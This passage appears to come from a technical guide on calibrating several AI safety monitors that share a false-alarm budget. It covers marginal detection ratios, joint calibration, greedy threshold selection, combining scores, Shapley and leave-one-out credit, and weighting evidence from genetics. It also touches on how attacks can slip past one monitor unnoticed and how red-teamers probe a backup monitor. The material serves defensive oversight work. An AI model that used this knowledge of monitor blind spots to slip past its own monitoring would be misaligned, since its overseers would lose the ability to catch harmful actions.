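| Loosen C | 9 | 9 | 20 | 20 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

A has the better raw ratio, but C has the better marginal ratio. The marginal ratio is the right one to use, since C's step catches three more new cases than A's and adds ten fewer new false alarms. Removing duplicates from only one side of the ratio can make the comparison worse. An operator who removed only the duplicate false alarms would give A a ratio of 30 to 30, or 1.0.

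Harm is far more common in a test set than in live traffic, so reviewers would never see as many as 0.45 detections per false alarm. The ranking still holds in live traffic if the test cases resemble the harm that occurs there.

Some monitors can't be loosened in small steps. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found that 99.8% of the scores from a guard model that reasons before giving a verdict were at zero or one. With false alarms limited to 1%, the model kept only about a tenth of its detections. An operator has to treat a monitor like this as either on or off, and compute the ratio for the whole change from off to on.

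### Calibrating all the monitors together

When false alarms overlap, Bonferroni leaves part of the budget unused. An operator can recover it through joint calibration, by running all the monitors on the same harmless traffic and setting their thresholds by the combined false-alarm rate. With fixed weights wⱼ, monitor j raises an alarm when its p-value is at most wⱼc. The operator increases the common multiplier c until the share of harmless items flagged by at least one monitor reaches the budget.

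Suppose five monitors share a false-alarm budget of 0.5%. Bonferroni gives each a rate of 0.1%, but the monitors often flag the same harmless items, so their combined rate is only 0.3%. If the overlap stays proportional as the thresholds loosen, the operator can raise each monitor's rate to about 0.167%. A monitor of strength 3 then detects 52.6% of its threat, up from 46.4%. For two identical monitors, joint calibration recovers all of the budget that Bonferroni leaves unused.

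The combined rate is also easier to verify than the individual shares. By Gao's formula, certifying a combined rate of 0.5% takes at least 598 harmless cases, about a fifth of the number needed to certify a single share of 0.1%.

This advantage shrinks if the operator tries many combinations of thresholds on the same data and keeps the best one, because some combinations will look better than they are. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), which chooses two thresholds for a language-model judge, points out that an error bound holding for each pair separately may not hold for the pair chosen as best. Applying a Bonferroni correction to all candidate pairs restores the guarantee, but the resulting bound is very loose because neighboring thresholds select almost the same items.

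A simpler method is to choose the weights on one sample and the multiplier on another. *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (2026) takes a similar approach for models that return a set of possible answers. Its method learns adjustments from one sample, then sets a single cutoff on fresh data so that the error guarantee applies to the complete system. According to the paper, this method doesn't always beat separate thresholds, because a single cutoff can work poorly for some groups.

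The more the monitors overlap, the more budget there is to recover. Some gravitational-wave analyses multiply a candidate's false-alarm rate by the number of search programs, as in a Bonferroni correction. *A Unified p_astro for Gravitational Waves* (Banagiri, Berry and colleagues, 2023) calls this conservative because the programs look for similar signals, and notes that two identical programs would need no correction.

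At the other extreme, *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* (2026) tested software that checks identity photos against 14 criteria. A Bonferroni split allowed a 0.7% error for each criterion, or about 10% in total, and the measured chance of at least one error was 9%. The errors evidently overlapped very little, so joint calibration could have recovered only about one percentage point of the budget. Because the individual limits were so strict, the software sent about 96% of the photos back for a retake. Joint calibration can't help much when many unrelated checks share a small budget.

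Some developers calibrate each monitor separately even when an alarm from any one of them counts as an alarm for the whole system. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) combined a monitor that looks for signs of failure in a robot's current camera images with one that predicts the result of the robot's next actions. It set each monitor's thresholds on successful runs, at false-alarm levels between 5% and 25%, and raised an alarm if either monitor did. Even if each monitor meets its level exactly, the combined false-alarm rate could be up to twice as high.

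Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs without a false alarm. With one robot-control model, the pair of monitors reached 77.0% on this measure, and the better single monitor reached 76.4%. With another model, the pair reached 86.5% and the better single monitor 83.8%. Adding the second monitor therefore raised the detection rate by 1.2 and 5.4 percentage points more than it raised the false-alarm rate. But the pair was allowed more false alarms than either monitor alone, so these results don't show whether it would do better on an equal budget.

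Joint calibration gives up Bonferroni's main strength, which is that the budget holds however the false alarms overlap. In the example with five monitors at 0.167% each, a million harmless items produce 5,000 false alarms. If the overlap disappeared, the same items would produce about 8,300, and an operator who tracked only the monitors' individual false-alarm rates would not notice, because those rates would not have changed.

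An improvement to one monitor could cause this. Suppose monitor A's developers stop it from flagging harmless security questions that monitor B also flags. The combined false-alarm rate stays the same, because B still flags them. If the developers then let A flag more items until it returns to its old false-alarm rate, its new false alarms may fall on items that no other monitor flags, which would raise the combined rate. An operator who calibrates the monitors jointly should count the distinct flagged items every day and recalibrate all the monitors when any of them changes. Capping the sum of the individual rates, at 0.7% for example, would limit how far the combined rate could rise if the monitors suddenly overlapped less.

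### A greedy algorithm for choosing thresholds

An operator can choose thresholds by repeatedly taking the step with the best marginal ratio. This requires every monitor's score on every item in two samples, one of harmless traffic and one of labeled harmful cases.

1. Start with every monitor off.
2. For each monitor, consider every threshold looser than its current one. Count the harmful cases that the change would newly catch, weighted by severity, and the harmless items that it would newly flag.
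3. Discard changes that would exceed the budget. Among the rest, make the change with the most new detections per new false alarm. Any change that adds detections and no false alarms goes first.
4. Recount everything, because the last change may have made other changes less useful or less costly.
5. Repeat until no change fits or the best ratio is below the lowest exchange rate the operator will accept.
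6. Compare the result with the best single monitor using the whole budget, and keep whichever catches more.
7. Try tightening each monitor and spending the freed budget elsewhere. Then measure the combined false-alarm rate on fresh traffic.

Step 2 covers all looser thresholds because loosening a monitor slightly may catch nothing new, while loosening it further may catch a lot. Step 4 matters because the monitors overlap. In the earlier example, loosening A would have added 6 cases and 30 harmless items, a ratio of 0.20. If the operator loosens C first, and C's new alarms include 2 of those cases and 6 of those harmless items, then loosening A would add only 4 cases and 24 harmless items, and its ratio would fall to 0.17.

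Choosing the monitor with the best ratio at each step doesn't always produce the best set. Suppose the budget is 100 false alarms and monitor X catches 10 harmful cases with 60 false alarms. Four other monitors catch 8 cases each, with no overlap among them or with X. Each of the four flags the same 100 harmless items, none of which X flags. X catches 0.17 cases per false alarm and the others catch 0.08, so the algorithm starts with X. That leaves 40 false alarms, too few to add any other monitor, so the algorithm stops at 10 detections. The four other monitors together would have caught 32 cases within the same budget.

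Better guarantees exist for ordinary coverage problems. Detections show diminishing returns, because a monitor never adds more new detections to a set of monitors than it would add to part of that set. This property is called submodularity. *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control* (2026), a survey, gives the standard result for an operator who can choose a fixed number of monitors. If the operator adds the monitor with the most new detections at each step, the chosen set catches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best set of the same size would catch.

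*Submodular Optimization with Submodular Cover and Submodular Knapsack Constraints* (Iyer and Bilmes, 2013) explains that the 63% guarantee also holds when each option uses its own fixed amount of the budget, provided the algorithm ranks options by gain per unit of budget and tries every set of three as a starting point. But the number of false alarms a monitor adds isn't fixed. It falls when other monitors already flag the same harmless items, because the combined false-alarm rate is also a union and so has diminishing returns. In the example, each of the four monitors has a high false-alarm rate on its own, but their combined rate is much lower than the sum of the four.

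For constraints of this kind, Iyer and Bilmes could guarantee only 1/n of the best result, where n is the number of options. Their greedy rule picks the option with the largest gain that fits the budget, regardless of how much of the budget it uses. They thought a rule that considers both gain and budget use might do better, but they did not analyse one. *Submodular Maximization under Supermodular Constraint* (2026) analyses the ratio of marginal gain to marginal budget use, but it assumes that an option uses more of the budget when added to a larger set, whereas with overlapping false alarms it uses less.

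Iyer and Bilmes also propose a method whose guarantee depends on how much the monitors' false alarms overlap. It first counts each monitor's full individual false-alarm rate against the budget, as Bonferroni does, and finds a good set of monitors. It then recalculates how much each monitor counts, given the current set, and repeats. Suppose the monitors' thresholds are fixed, at most five monitors fit in the budget, and at least 80% of each candidate's false alarms are on items that no other candidate flags. The method then catches at least 63% of what the best choice could catch with 84% of the budget. If only 10% of each candidate's false alarms are on such items, the method is guaranteed to catch at least 63% of what the best choice could catch with 28% of the budget.

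These are worst-case figures, and Iyer and Bilmes found that their algorithms typically did much better in experiments. An operator with few monitors can check every combination of settings instead of using a greedy method. Five monitors with ten settings each, including off, have 100,000 combinations, and a computer can count the detections and false alarms for each one, but ten monitors have ten billion. A small set of harmful examples may limit the result more than the search method does. With 52 dangerous commands, as in Anthropic's test of its coding monitor, one extra detection changes the measured detection rate by almost two percentage points, and many combinations will tie.

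### Why not combine the scores?

Even the best separate thresholds may be much worse than a single threshold on a combined score. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result in statistics, shows that for any limit on false alarms, the rule that detects the most harmful items is to flag those with the highest likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing a given set of scores on a harmful item divided by the chance of seeing the same set on a harmless one. Flagging an item whenever any monitor passes its threshold is another rule based on the same scores, so it can't detect more than the likelihood-ratio rule at the same false-alarm limit.

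Combining the monitors' scores can catch many more harmful items than setting a separate threshold for each monitor. In the example where independent monitors of strengths 3 and 4 watch the same threat, the likelihood ratio depends on three times the first score plus four times the second, and this sum works like a single monitor of strength 5. With a false-alarm budget of 0.2%, it catches 98.3% of the harmful items, while the best separate thresholds catch 90.7%. An item that scores 2.5 on both monitors falls below the separate thresholds of 3.26 and 2.98, but the combined rule flags it because harmless items rarely score that high on both. The gain is smaller if the monitors make similar mistakes, and there is no gain if they are identical.

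In *Optimal ROC Curve for a Combination of Classifiers*, Barreno, Cárdenas and Tygar (2007) apply the Neyman-Pearson lemma to classifiers that give only yes-or-no verdicts. They rank every possible pattern of verdicts by its likelihood ratio and flag items from the top of the ranking. In one of their examples, both classifiers are better than chance, yet an alarm from the second one alone is only a third as likely on a positive item as on a negative one. Flagging every item with an alarm would be a mistake in that case, because an alarm from the second classifier alone is evidence that the item is negative. *Combining Cost Constrained Runtime Monitors for AI Safety* (2025) also uses the lemma to combine AI monitors under a budget.

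The main difficulty is getting enough data to estimate how often each pattern of verdicts occurs on harmful items. There are 2ⁿ patterns for n monitors, so five monitors have 32 and ten have 1,024, most of which would never appear among 52 harmful examples. Continuous scores need a formula instead of a list of patterns, but *Combining Biomarkers by Maximizing the True Positive Rate* (2019) shows that the best formula can have six coefficients even for two normally distributed scores. Barreno and colleagues' combinations beat the individual classifiers on new data from four public datasets, but each dataset provided roughly 1,000 to 30,000 training examples, and the researchers were still uncertain how well the method works when there are estimation errors.

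Scarce data is a weaker argument against a simple weighted sum, which has few coefficients to estimate. The other reasons for separate thresholds have more to do with how companies run monitors. One team may maintain the monitor for cyberattacks and another the monitor for biological threats. With separate budgets, each team can retrain its own monitor and check it against its own share, while a combined score needs new weights whenever any monitor changes. Separate thresholds also make alarms easier to explain. A reviewer who receives an alarm from the cyberattack monitor knows what to look for, but a high combined score may come from four mildly raised scores with no obvious common cause.

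Traffic also changes over time. If harmless items begin to score higher on one monitor, that monitor's alarm count rises, and the operator can raise its threshold without changing the others. With a combined score, the operator first has to work out which monitor caused the extra alarms.

An operator can use different approaches for different monitors. If one team runs two monitors for the same threat and has enough labeled examples of harm, it can merge their scores and treat them as one monitor with one share of the budget. The merged monitor has to reach the same exchange rate as the others.

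## How to credit a monitor that repeats another's alerts

To set thresholds, an operator only has to count new detections and new false alarms. When the operator later reviews the monitors, pays outside suppliers or splits the cost of reviewing alarms among teams, it also has to decide which monitor deserves credit for a case that several flagged. There are at least four rules for doing this, and they can rank the same monitors very differently.

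Suppose monitors A, B and C run on a test set of 100 harmful cases. A flags 60 of them. B flags 58, all of which A flags too. C flags 20, five of which both A and B also flag and 15 of which neither does. Together the three monitors flag 75 cases.

| Flagged by | Cases |
|---|---|
| A only | 2 |
| A and B | 53 |
| A, B and C | 5 |
| C only | 15 |
| No monitor | 25 |

### Four rules for credit

The simplest rule credits a monitor with every case it detects. The counts here add up to 138, although the monitors caught only 75 distinct cases. The counts are still useful for checking that a monitor works, for example before and after an update, because changes to the other monitors don't affect its count.

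First-to-flag credit gives each case to the monitor that raised the earliest alarm, so it requires a timestamp for every alarm. It suits decisions about speed, such as whether to pay for a faster monitor, but is a poor guide to other decisions. If B always finishes a second after A, B gets no credit. Making B two seconds faster could then move up to 58 cases from A to B without catching any more harm.

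Leave-one-out credit is the number of detections the operator would lose by removing one monitor and leaving the others as they are. It is suited to deciding whether to switch off a single monitor.

A monitor's Shapley credit is the average number of detections it adds, taken over every order in which the operator could install the monitors. The credits always add up to the total number of cases caught, so the rule suits dividing a fixed sum, such as a payment to several suppliers.

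| Rule | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All detections | 60 | 58 | 20 | 138 |
| Leave-one-out | 2 | 0 | 15 | 17 |
| Shapley | 30.2 | 28.2 | 16.7 | 75 |

### Shapley credit splits each case equally

Lloyd Shapley introduced the rule in 1953 as a way to value each player's part in a cooperative game. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes it as a player's expected contribution to the players who arrived earlier, when all players arrive in random order. Three monitors can arrive in six possible orders.

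| Order of installation | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 | 0 | 15 |
| A, C, B | 60 | 0 | 15 |
| B, A, C | 2 | 58 | 15 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 58 | 15 |
| C, A, B | 55 | 0 | 20 |
| C, B, A | 2 | 53 | 20 |
| Average | 30.2 | 28.2 | 16.7 |

A quicker way to get these averages is to consider each case separately. If k monitors flag a case, the one that comes first in the order adds the detection and the rest add nothing. Each of the k monitors is equally likely to come first, so each gets 1/k of the credit for it. Brajovic, Kreplin and Huber (2026) use the same argument in *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* to prove that interchangeable training examples share their credit equally.

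The credit for the whole test set is the sum of the credits for each case. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, make this additivity one of three conditions for a fair way to value data, and show that only Shapley credit, up to a constant multiple, meets all three. For A, the sum is

2 + 53/2 + 5/3 ≈ 30.2.

If some cases are more severe than others, the monitors that flag a case divide its severity score in the same way.

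The shortcut saves a lot of work because an operator only needs to know which monitors flagged each case. Ten monitors have more than 3.6 million possible orders, and Ghorbani and Zou had to estimate their credits by sampling orders at random. The shortcut works because one alarm is enough to catch a case, and it would fail if the monitors had to vote.

The same division gives each monitor a share of the responsibility for false alarms. If k monitors flag a harmless item and the software merges their alarms into one case, each is responsible for 1/k of a review. In *The Shapley Value of Classifiers in Ensemble Games*, Rozemberczki and Sarkar (2021) also measure responsibility for right and wrong decisions separately, for groups of classifiers that vote on each item. They found that the larger neural networks in one group had more responsibility for both its correct decisions and its mistakes,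 so a large share of the credit is not enough to show that a classifier is worth using.

Suppose that, among a million harmless items, A alone flags 400, B alone 300, C alone 500, and A and B both flag another 600. The total is 1,800 false alarms. Splitting the shared 600 equally between A and B makes A's share 400 + 300 = 700, B's 300 + 300 = 600, and C's 500.

| Monitor | Shapley credit | Share of false alarms | Credit per 1,000 | New detections | New false alarms | New detections per 1,000 |
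|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30.2 | 700 | 43 | 2 | 400 | 5 |
| B | 28.2 | 600 | 47 | 0 | 300 | 0 |
| C | 16.7 | 500 | 33 | 15 | 500 | 30 |

B is the best value by Shapley share, and C is the worst. The ranking reverses if the operator counts only what each monitor adds to the other two. An operator who removed C because of its share would lose 15 detections, while removing B would lose none and free 300 false alarms in the budget.

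One of Shapley's examples helps explain why the rule gives so much credit to a monitor that adds nothing. A pair of gloves sells for a dollar, two people own one right glove each, and a third person owns a left glove. Leave-one-out credit gives the owners of the right gloves nothing, because either glove can replace the other. Shapley credit gives them about 17 cents each and the owner of the left glove 67 cents, because either right glove would be essential if the other's owner stayed away. This makes sense when separate owners have to agree on a split. An operator who controls all the monitors doesn't have to bargain with anyone, and needs to know what would happen if one of them were removed.

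### The duplicate problem

Leave-one-out credit measures how many detections an operator would lose by removing one monitor, but adding two monitors' credits doesn't always give the loss from removing both. A's credit is 2 and B's is 0, so both look nearly worthless. Yet an operator who removes both loses 55 detections and is left with only the 20 cases that C catches.

Researchers disagree about whether leave-one-out credit is flawed because it gives duplicates zero. Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar (2018), in *A Marketplace for Data*, consider two sellers with identical data. Leave-one-out credit would pay both of them nothing, however valuable the data, which they call "clearly undesirable". *Feature Importance* (2023), which compares ways of measuring how much a statistical model relies on each input variable, defends the zero because a model can drop an exact duplicate of another variable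 and predict just as well. Both arguments are sound, but the first concerns how much to pay sellers and the second concerns what is lost when a duplicate is removed. An operator who removes one of two identical monitors loses no detections, so zero is correct for that decision, but removing both loses any detections that only those two made.

An operator can avoid that mistake by removing one monitor at a time and recomputing the credits after each removal. Removing B raises A's leave-one-out credit from 2 to 55, and removing A instead raises B's from 0 to 53, so in either case the remaining monitor's credit reflects its actual value.

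But removing monitors one at a time can hide savings. In the example, removing A frees 400 false alarms and removing B frees 300, but removing both frees 1,300 because they share the other 600. If several monitors flag almost the same harmless items, removing any one of them frees almost none of the budget, and the operator may never notice how much of it they use as a group. It is worth testing the removal of whole groups too, starting with monitors that overlap heavily or use the same underlying model. Ten monitors have only 45 pairs, so checking every pair is easy.

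A zero on 100 test cases also doesn't prove that B never catches anything alone. If the test cases are a random sample of the harm the operator expects, the share that only B catches could still be as high as about 3%, the upper limit at 95% confidence.

Ranking the monitors once by Shapley credit and removing them from the bottom up can also eliminate a whole group of duplicates. Brajovic and colleagues illustrate this with eight training examples in groups of three, two, two and one. The groups are equally valuable, and the model needs at least one example from each. The three examples in the largest group split its value three ways, so they rank lowest and this method removes all three first, even though removing four examples in a different order would still leave one from every group.

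The same researchers tested a related rule, Banzhaf credit, on real data. It averages what a member adds to each possible set of the other members, counting every set equally. On four of six datasets, a model trained on the 5% of examples with the most credit was less accurate than one trained on a random 5%. Brajovic and colleagues attribute such failures to removing whole groups of similar examples.

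Ranking by Shapley credit sometimes works well. Rozemberczki and Sarkar ranked 50 decision trees this way and built smaller groups from the top of the list. These groups beat those chosen by other methods on two of three datasets. Each tree used a random selection of features, so there were probably few near-copies among them. Ghorbani and Zou found Shapley credit better than leave-one-out credit at finding mislabeled training examples. With two of their three models, leave-one-out did about as well as inspecting examples at random, partly because removing one example and retraining a model changes its performance by a tiny, noisy amount. Removing a monitor avoids this problem, because the operator can identify exactly which test cases the remaining monitors no longer catch.

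### Gaining credit by copying a monitor

Shapley credit rewards copies, which is the opposite fault to that of leave-one-out credit. If two sellers offer identical data, each gets half the credit, but Agarwal and colleagues point out that if one of them lists the data twice, that seller gets two thirds. Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, prove that making a copy never lowers an owner's total Shapley credit when contributions have diminishing returns, as detections do.

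*Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) measured the effect of copying data when two parties pooled images of handwritten digits to train a classifier. One party had zeros and eights, and the other had twos and eights. As the second party added up to four copies of its data, its total credit across the copies rose and the honest party's credit fell.

Suppose B's owner installs an identical copy of B. Three monitors now flag each of the 53 cases that only A and B used to flag, and B's owner runs two of the three.

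| | A's owner | B's owner | C's owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of B | 30.2 | 28.2 | 16.7 |
| Two copies of B | 20.9 | 37.8 | 16.3 |
| Ten copies of B | 7.2 | 52.3 | 15.4 |

With two copies, B's owner gets the most credit, although B still catches nothing that A misses. *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021) raises a similar objection to Shapley credit in regression, where an important variable's credit shrinks toward zero as the number of its correlated copies grows.

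Counting false alarms against owners by the same rule only partly discourages copying. The second copy raises the owner's share of false alarms by 17%, from 600 to 700, but raises their credit by 34%.

The owner of a monitor gains by splitting it in two only if both parts flag some of the same items. Otherwise, the number of monitors flagging each item stays the same. This overlap can also occur without any intent to cheat, for example if a team keeps its old monitor running alongside a new version.

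Banzhaf credit is more robust to copying. Han and colleagues prove that one copy leaves the owner's total credit unchanged and that further copies reduce it. In the example, B's owner still has 27.75 after adding a copy, but A's credit falls from 29.75 to about 15.9, so B's owner still overtakes A's owner.

Banzhaf credits also don't add up to the number of cases caught. *Data Banzhaf* (2022) notes that this doesn't matter if the aim is only to rank the members. But an operator dividing a fixed payment has to rescale the credits first, and the copy would then raise the share of B's owner from 38% to 47%.

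A simpler solution is to divide the credit for each case equally among the owners whose monitors flagged it, regardless of how many monitors each owner runs. Credit then stays the same when an owner adds a copy of its own monitor. Anonymous sellers in a data market could get around this rule by using several names, but a company knows which team runs each of its own monitors.

If one monitor derives from another, the operator may want to credit the original first. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) argues for this in data markets, where a company could otherwise duplicate a dataset and split the credit evenly with the people who created it. If B's developers trained it to imitate A, the operator could average over only the three orders in which A comes before B. A then gets 58.3, B gets 0 and C gets 16.7, which still add up to 75.

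### What a duplicate can still add

B may be useful even if it adds no new detections. It can make an alarm from A more believable, give an earlier warning, or take over when A fails. The operator has to measure each of these separately, because none of them appears in a count of new detections.

B repeats 58 of A's 60 detections but only 600 of A's 1,000 false alarms. If live traffic has ten harmful items per million harmless ones, about one in 100 of the alarms that A and B share would be real, compared with one in 2,000 of A's other alarms. The second figure is very uncertain because it rests on only two test cases, but the difference suggests that reviewers should look at the shared alarms first.

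B can be useful in this way without raising any alarms of its own. The operator can use B's scores only to sort A's alarms, so B's 300 separate false alarms never reach a reviewer. Ignoring every A alarm that B doesn't confirm would remove another 400 false alarms but lose two detections. The operator can measure the value of confirmation as the number of reviews it saves for a given number of detections.

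Agreement from monitor B helps sort monitor A's true alarms from its false ones only if B confirms a larger share of the true ones. An exact copy of A would confirm every alarm, so its agreement would not help.

B's credit also depends on how many alarms it takes to trigger a response. In Rozemberczki and Sarkar's voting groups, a classifier earns credit when its vote takes the total past the cutoff. Suppose an operator suspends an account automatically only if at least two monitors flag it. The three monitors then catch 58 cases, and B's leave-one-out credit is 53 instead of 0. C's credit falls from 15 to 0, because the 15 cases that only C flags no longer trigger a suspension.

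To measure how much earlier B makes the warning, the operator needs timestamps for the harmful cases and can compare the time of the first alarm with and without B. An average time saved can mislead, because ten seconds may be useless in one case and decisive in another. It is better to set a deadline, such as the moment before an agent runs a command, and treat any later alarm as a miss.

For example, A might meet the deadline in 40 of its 60 cases and B in 50 of its 58, including 38 of A's 40. If C doesn't flag any of B's other 12 cases in time, B's leave-one-out credit rises from 0 to 12 timely detections, which the operator can weigh against B's new false alarms.

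The operator can measure B's value as a backup by switching A off in the test and counting how many more cases the remaining monitors catch with B than without it. Here the difference is 53. If A is out of service 1% of the time and B keeps working, B adds about half a detection per 100 harmful cases on average.

That is far below B's Shapley credit of 28.2. With three monitors, Shapley credit gives equal weight to what B adds alone, with one other monitor and with both. Banzhaf credit is what B would add if each of the other monitors worked half the time. For monitors that rarely fail, leave-one-out credit is much closer to what B actually adds.

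If A crashes, the operator will probably notice and can switch B on, so B need not use any of the false-alarm budget in normal operation. If attackers find a way to phrase requests so that A misses them, the failure is harder to notice, because A keeps running and reports no errors. To catch this failure, B has to run all the time, but it can still do so without raising alerts. A sudden rise in items that only B flags would suggest that A has stopped working properly.

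The figure of 53 holds only if whatever disables A does not affect B. Two monitors on the same server may fail together, and two monitors built from the same model may miss the same attacks. To test for shared misses, the operator can have testers develop attacks until they get past A, then count how many B catches. If B catches few of them, it is a poor backup against such attacks, even if it catches nearly all of the ordinary cases that A does.

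## Simulations and genetic studies of weights learned from data

The best weights depend on how strong each monitor is and how common each threat is, and operators have to estimate both. If they choose weights using the same data they then test, they can break the false-alarm guarantee. Suppose ten independent tests share a 5% error budget, none has a real effect, and an analyst gives the whole budget to the test with the smallest p-value. The weights still average one, but the chance of a false rejection is about 40%, because any p-value of 5% or less now leads to a rejection.

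Geneticists have worked on this problem for about two decades, and their studies are probably the largest practical test of weighted error budgets. The results below come from genetics, drug trials and simulations, not from AI monitors.

### Learning weights without breaking the guarantee

The simplest safe source of weights is outside information, such as an earlier study of different people. The analyst fixes the weights before seeing the new results, so the weighted Bonferroni proof applies unchanged.

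An analyst without an earlier study can split the sample, estimate the effect strengths on one part and test on the other. Roeder and Wasserman report that this is no better than testing the full sample with equal weights, because the split leaves less data for the tests. Suppose 1,000 tests share a 5% budget and one effect has a strength of 4 in the full sample. An equally weighted test detects it 54% of the time. In half the sample its strength is 2.8, and a test with ten times the average weight detects it 32% of the time. The test would need about 65 times the average weight to reach 54% again.

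Splitting the data has a much smaller downside for an operator of monitors. A monitor's strength on a new item doesn't depend on how many old items the operator used to choose the weights, so the operator can learn the weights from last month's traffic and apply them to next month's. If labeled harmful cases are scarce, though, splitting makes the estimates of the weights noisier.

Another safe method uses a covariate, a piece of side information about each test. Ignatiadis, Klaus and colleagues (2016), in *Data-driven hypothesis weighting increases detection power in genome-scale multiple testing*, called their version independent hypothesis weighting. The covariate must be related to a test's power or its chance of having a real effect, but independent of the p-value when there is no effect.

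Ignatiadis and Huber (2017), in *Covariate powered cross-weighted multiple testing*, illustrate this with about 16 billion tests. Each test asked whether a genetic variant was linked to the activity of a region on the same chromosome, and the covariate was the distance between the two. Small p-values were much more common at short distances. The method works as follows:

1. Divide the tests into groups, called folds, that are independent of each other. In this example, the folds were chromosomes.
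2. For each fold, use the p-values in all the other folds to learn how the weight should depend on the covariate.
3. Apply that rule to the fold and rescale its weights to average one.
4. Run weighted Bonferroni on all the tests.

A test's own p-value never influences its weight, so the weighted Bonferroni proof still holds. The p-values within a fold can depend on each other in any way.

Roeder, Devlin and Wasserman, in *Improving power in genome-wide association studies*, use the tested data to choose weights but allow only one weight per group of tests, so a single lucky p-value has little effect on its own weight. The guarantee is only approximate, and it needs groups large enough to estimate their strengths well. Five monitors would be far too few to form such groups.

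### What genome scans gained from earlier studies

A linkage scan follows stretches of chromosome through families affected by a disease to find broad regions that may contain a relevant gene. An association study then tests individual variants, often hundreds of thousands of them. In *Using Linkage Genome Scans to Improve Power of Association in Genome Scans*, Roeder, Bacanu and colleagues (2006) proposed using linkage results to set the weights for an association study.

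Roeder and Wasserman tried this on a simulated genome with 100,000 association tests, 20 of which had real but weak effects. They gave the 5% of tests with the most promising linkage results ten times the weight of the rest, giving weights of 6.9 and 0.69. They found 2 of the 20 effects with equal weights and 5 with the linkage weights. They found up to 6 with other settings, and no setting they tried produced a false discovery.

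The simulations by Roeder, Devlin and Wasserman show more clearly what happens when the prior information is wrong. They used 10,000 tests in ten groups, with 100 real effects concentrated in five of the groups. When those five groups also held 1% of the tests without effects, about half of their tests had real effects, and weighting raised the detection rate by 14 percentage points. The gain fell to 5 points when they held 10% of the tests without effects, and weighting lowered the detection rate by 3 points when they held half.

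Misplacing the real effects could lead to a slightly larger loss. Moving half of them into the unpromising groups led to a loss of 5 points, but moving 90% led to a loss of only 2. The loss was larger with half moved because the promising groups still received large weights, which left less weight for the effects that had been moved. With 90% moved, the effects were scattered almost at random and the estimated weights were nearly equal.

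Results on real data were more modest. Roeder and Wasserman describe a study of height in 923 participants that found one significant variant with weights and none without. A study of bipolar disorder, which drew its weights from 11 earlier linkage studies, found four promising regions but no genome-wide significant result.

They also describe a study of nicotine dependence that gave variants in a favored set of receptor genes ten times the weight of other candidates. These variants made up 15% of those tested but 78% of the 39 the study identified. Much of that increase comes from the weighting itself, so it is weaker support for the weights than it looks. If none of the variants had any effect, the favored ones would still make up about 64% of the findings, because each would be ten times as likely to pass by chance. Operators can likewise mistake the effect of a monitor's large share of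 the budget for evidence that the share was justified. The monitor will raise more alarms and catch more harm than it would with a smaller share, whether or not the larger one was justified.

### Allowing for uncertainty about strength

The optimal-weight formula treats each strength as known. Dobriban and colleagues point out that if this were true, nobody would need a follow-up study. They assume instead that the strength follows a normal curve with mean η and standard deviation σ, both taken from earlier data. At threshold t, the average detection rate is then

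Q((t − η)/√(1 + σ²)),

where Q is again the area under the normal curve above a given point. They choose the weights that maximise the sum of these rates.

Suppose three monitors each have a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and their estimated strengths are 1, 3 and 5. If the estimates are exact, the monitors catch 1.8%, 46.4% and 97.2% of their threats. If each estimate has a standard deviation of 1, the expected detection rates are 7.0%, 47.5% and 91.2%. There is then less reason to treat the weak and strong monitors very differently, because the weak one may be better than estimated and the strong one may be worse.

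Dobriban and colleagues calculated large gains for optimal weights by assuming that strengths were known exactly. They also simulated 1,000 tests with uncertain strengths. Their weights for uncertain strengths detected more than equal weights, and did so more reliably than two simpler weighting methods, even when the simulation misstated the amount of uncertainty. In another simulation, these weights lost little detection power when the strengths were exact, while weights that assumed exact strengths lost a lot when the strengths were uncertain.

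They then used earlier genetic studies to weight later ones. The table shows how many separate regions of the genome each method found. For the last column, they tested only variants with a p-value below 0.0001 in the earlier study.

| Earlier study | New study | Equal weights | Strengths treated as exact | Strengths treated as uncertain | Top earlier results only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease | Coronary artery disease | 4 | 11 | 8 | 10 |
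| Blood lipids | Schizophrenia | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Kidney function | Coronary artery disease | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

Dobriban and colleagues call these results "somewhat inconclusive". All three weighting methods did well when both studies concerned the same disease, but none beat equal weights when the diseases differed. The earlier study's relevance seems to have mattered more than the choice of formula. Similarly, weights learned from simulated attacks that don't resemble real ones probably won't beat equal weights.

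The schizophrenia row also shows why it matters to count distinct detections. Weighting for uncertain strengths raised the number of significant variants from 116 to 223 but reduced the number of regions they came from, from four to one.

A minimum weight helps protect against bad prior information. *Weighted mining of massive collections of p-values by convex optimization* recommends setting both a minimum and a maximum. In its simulation with 10,000 tests, a minimum of up to 0.1 reduced power only slightly if the maximum was at least ten, but a maximum of two reduced power by at least half. An operator with a few monitors could use a higher minimum, such as 0.5. If an equal share is a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a monitor of strength 3 that the operator wrongly considers useless would then catch 39% of its threat, compared with 46% at an equal share and possibly nothing without a minimum.

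### Using a first experiment to weight a second

Drug regulators often want two trials that each show a treatment works. Robertson and Jaki use the first trial to set the weights for the second. They split the first trial's error budget equally among the treatments. Treatments that pass then share the second trial's whole budget, in the proportions most likely to confirm at least one of them. If none pass, they split the second budget equally too.

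The gains grow with the number of treatments. In simulations with five treatments, three of them equally effective, weighting raised the chance of confirming at least one in both trials by up to 16 percentage points. At a strength of about 2.5, the chance rose from roughly 70% to 80%. Weighting sometimes made treatments with moderate effects less likely to be confirmed when there were stronger ones. In one case with three treatments, the middle one's chance fell by up to 5 points. Robertson and Jaki also applied the method to six analyses from two real trials of an allergy eye drop, and none of the overall decisions changed.

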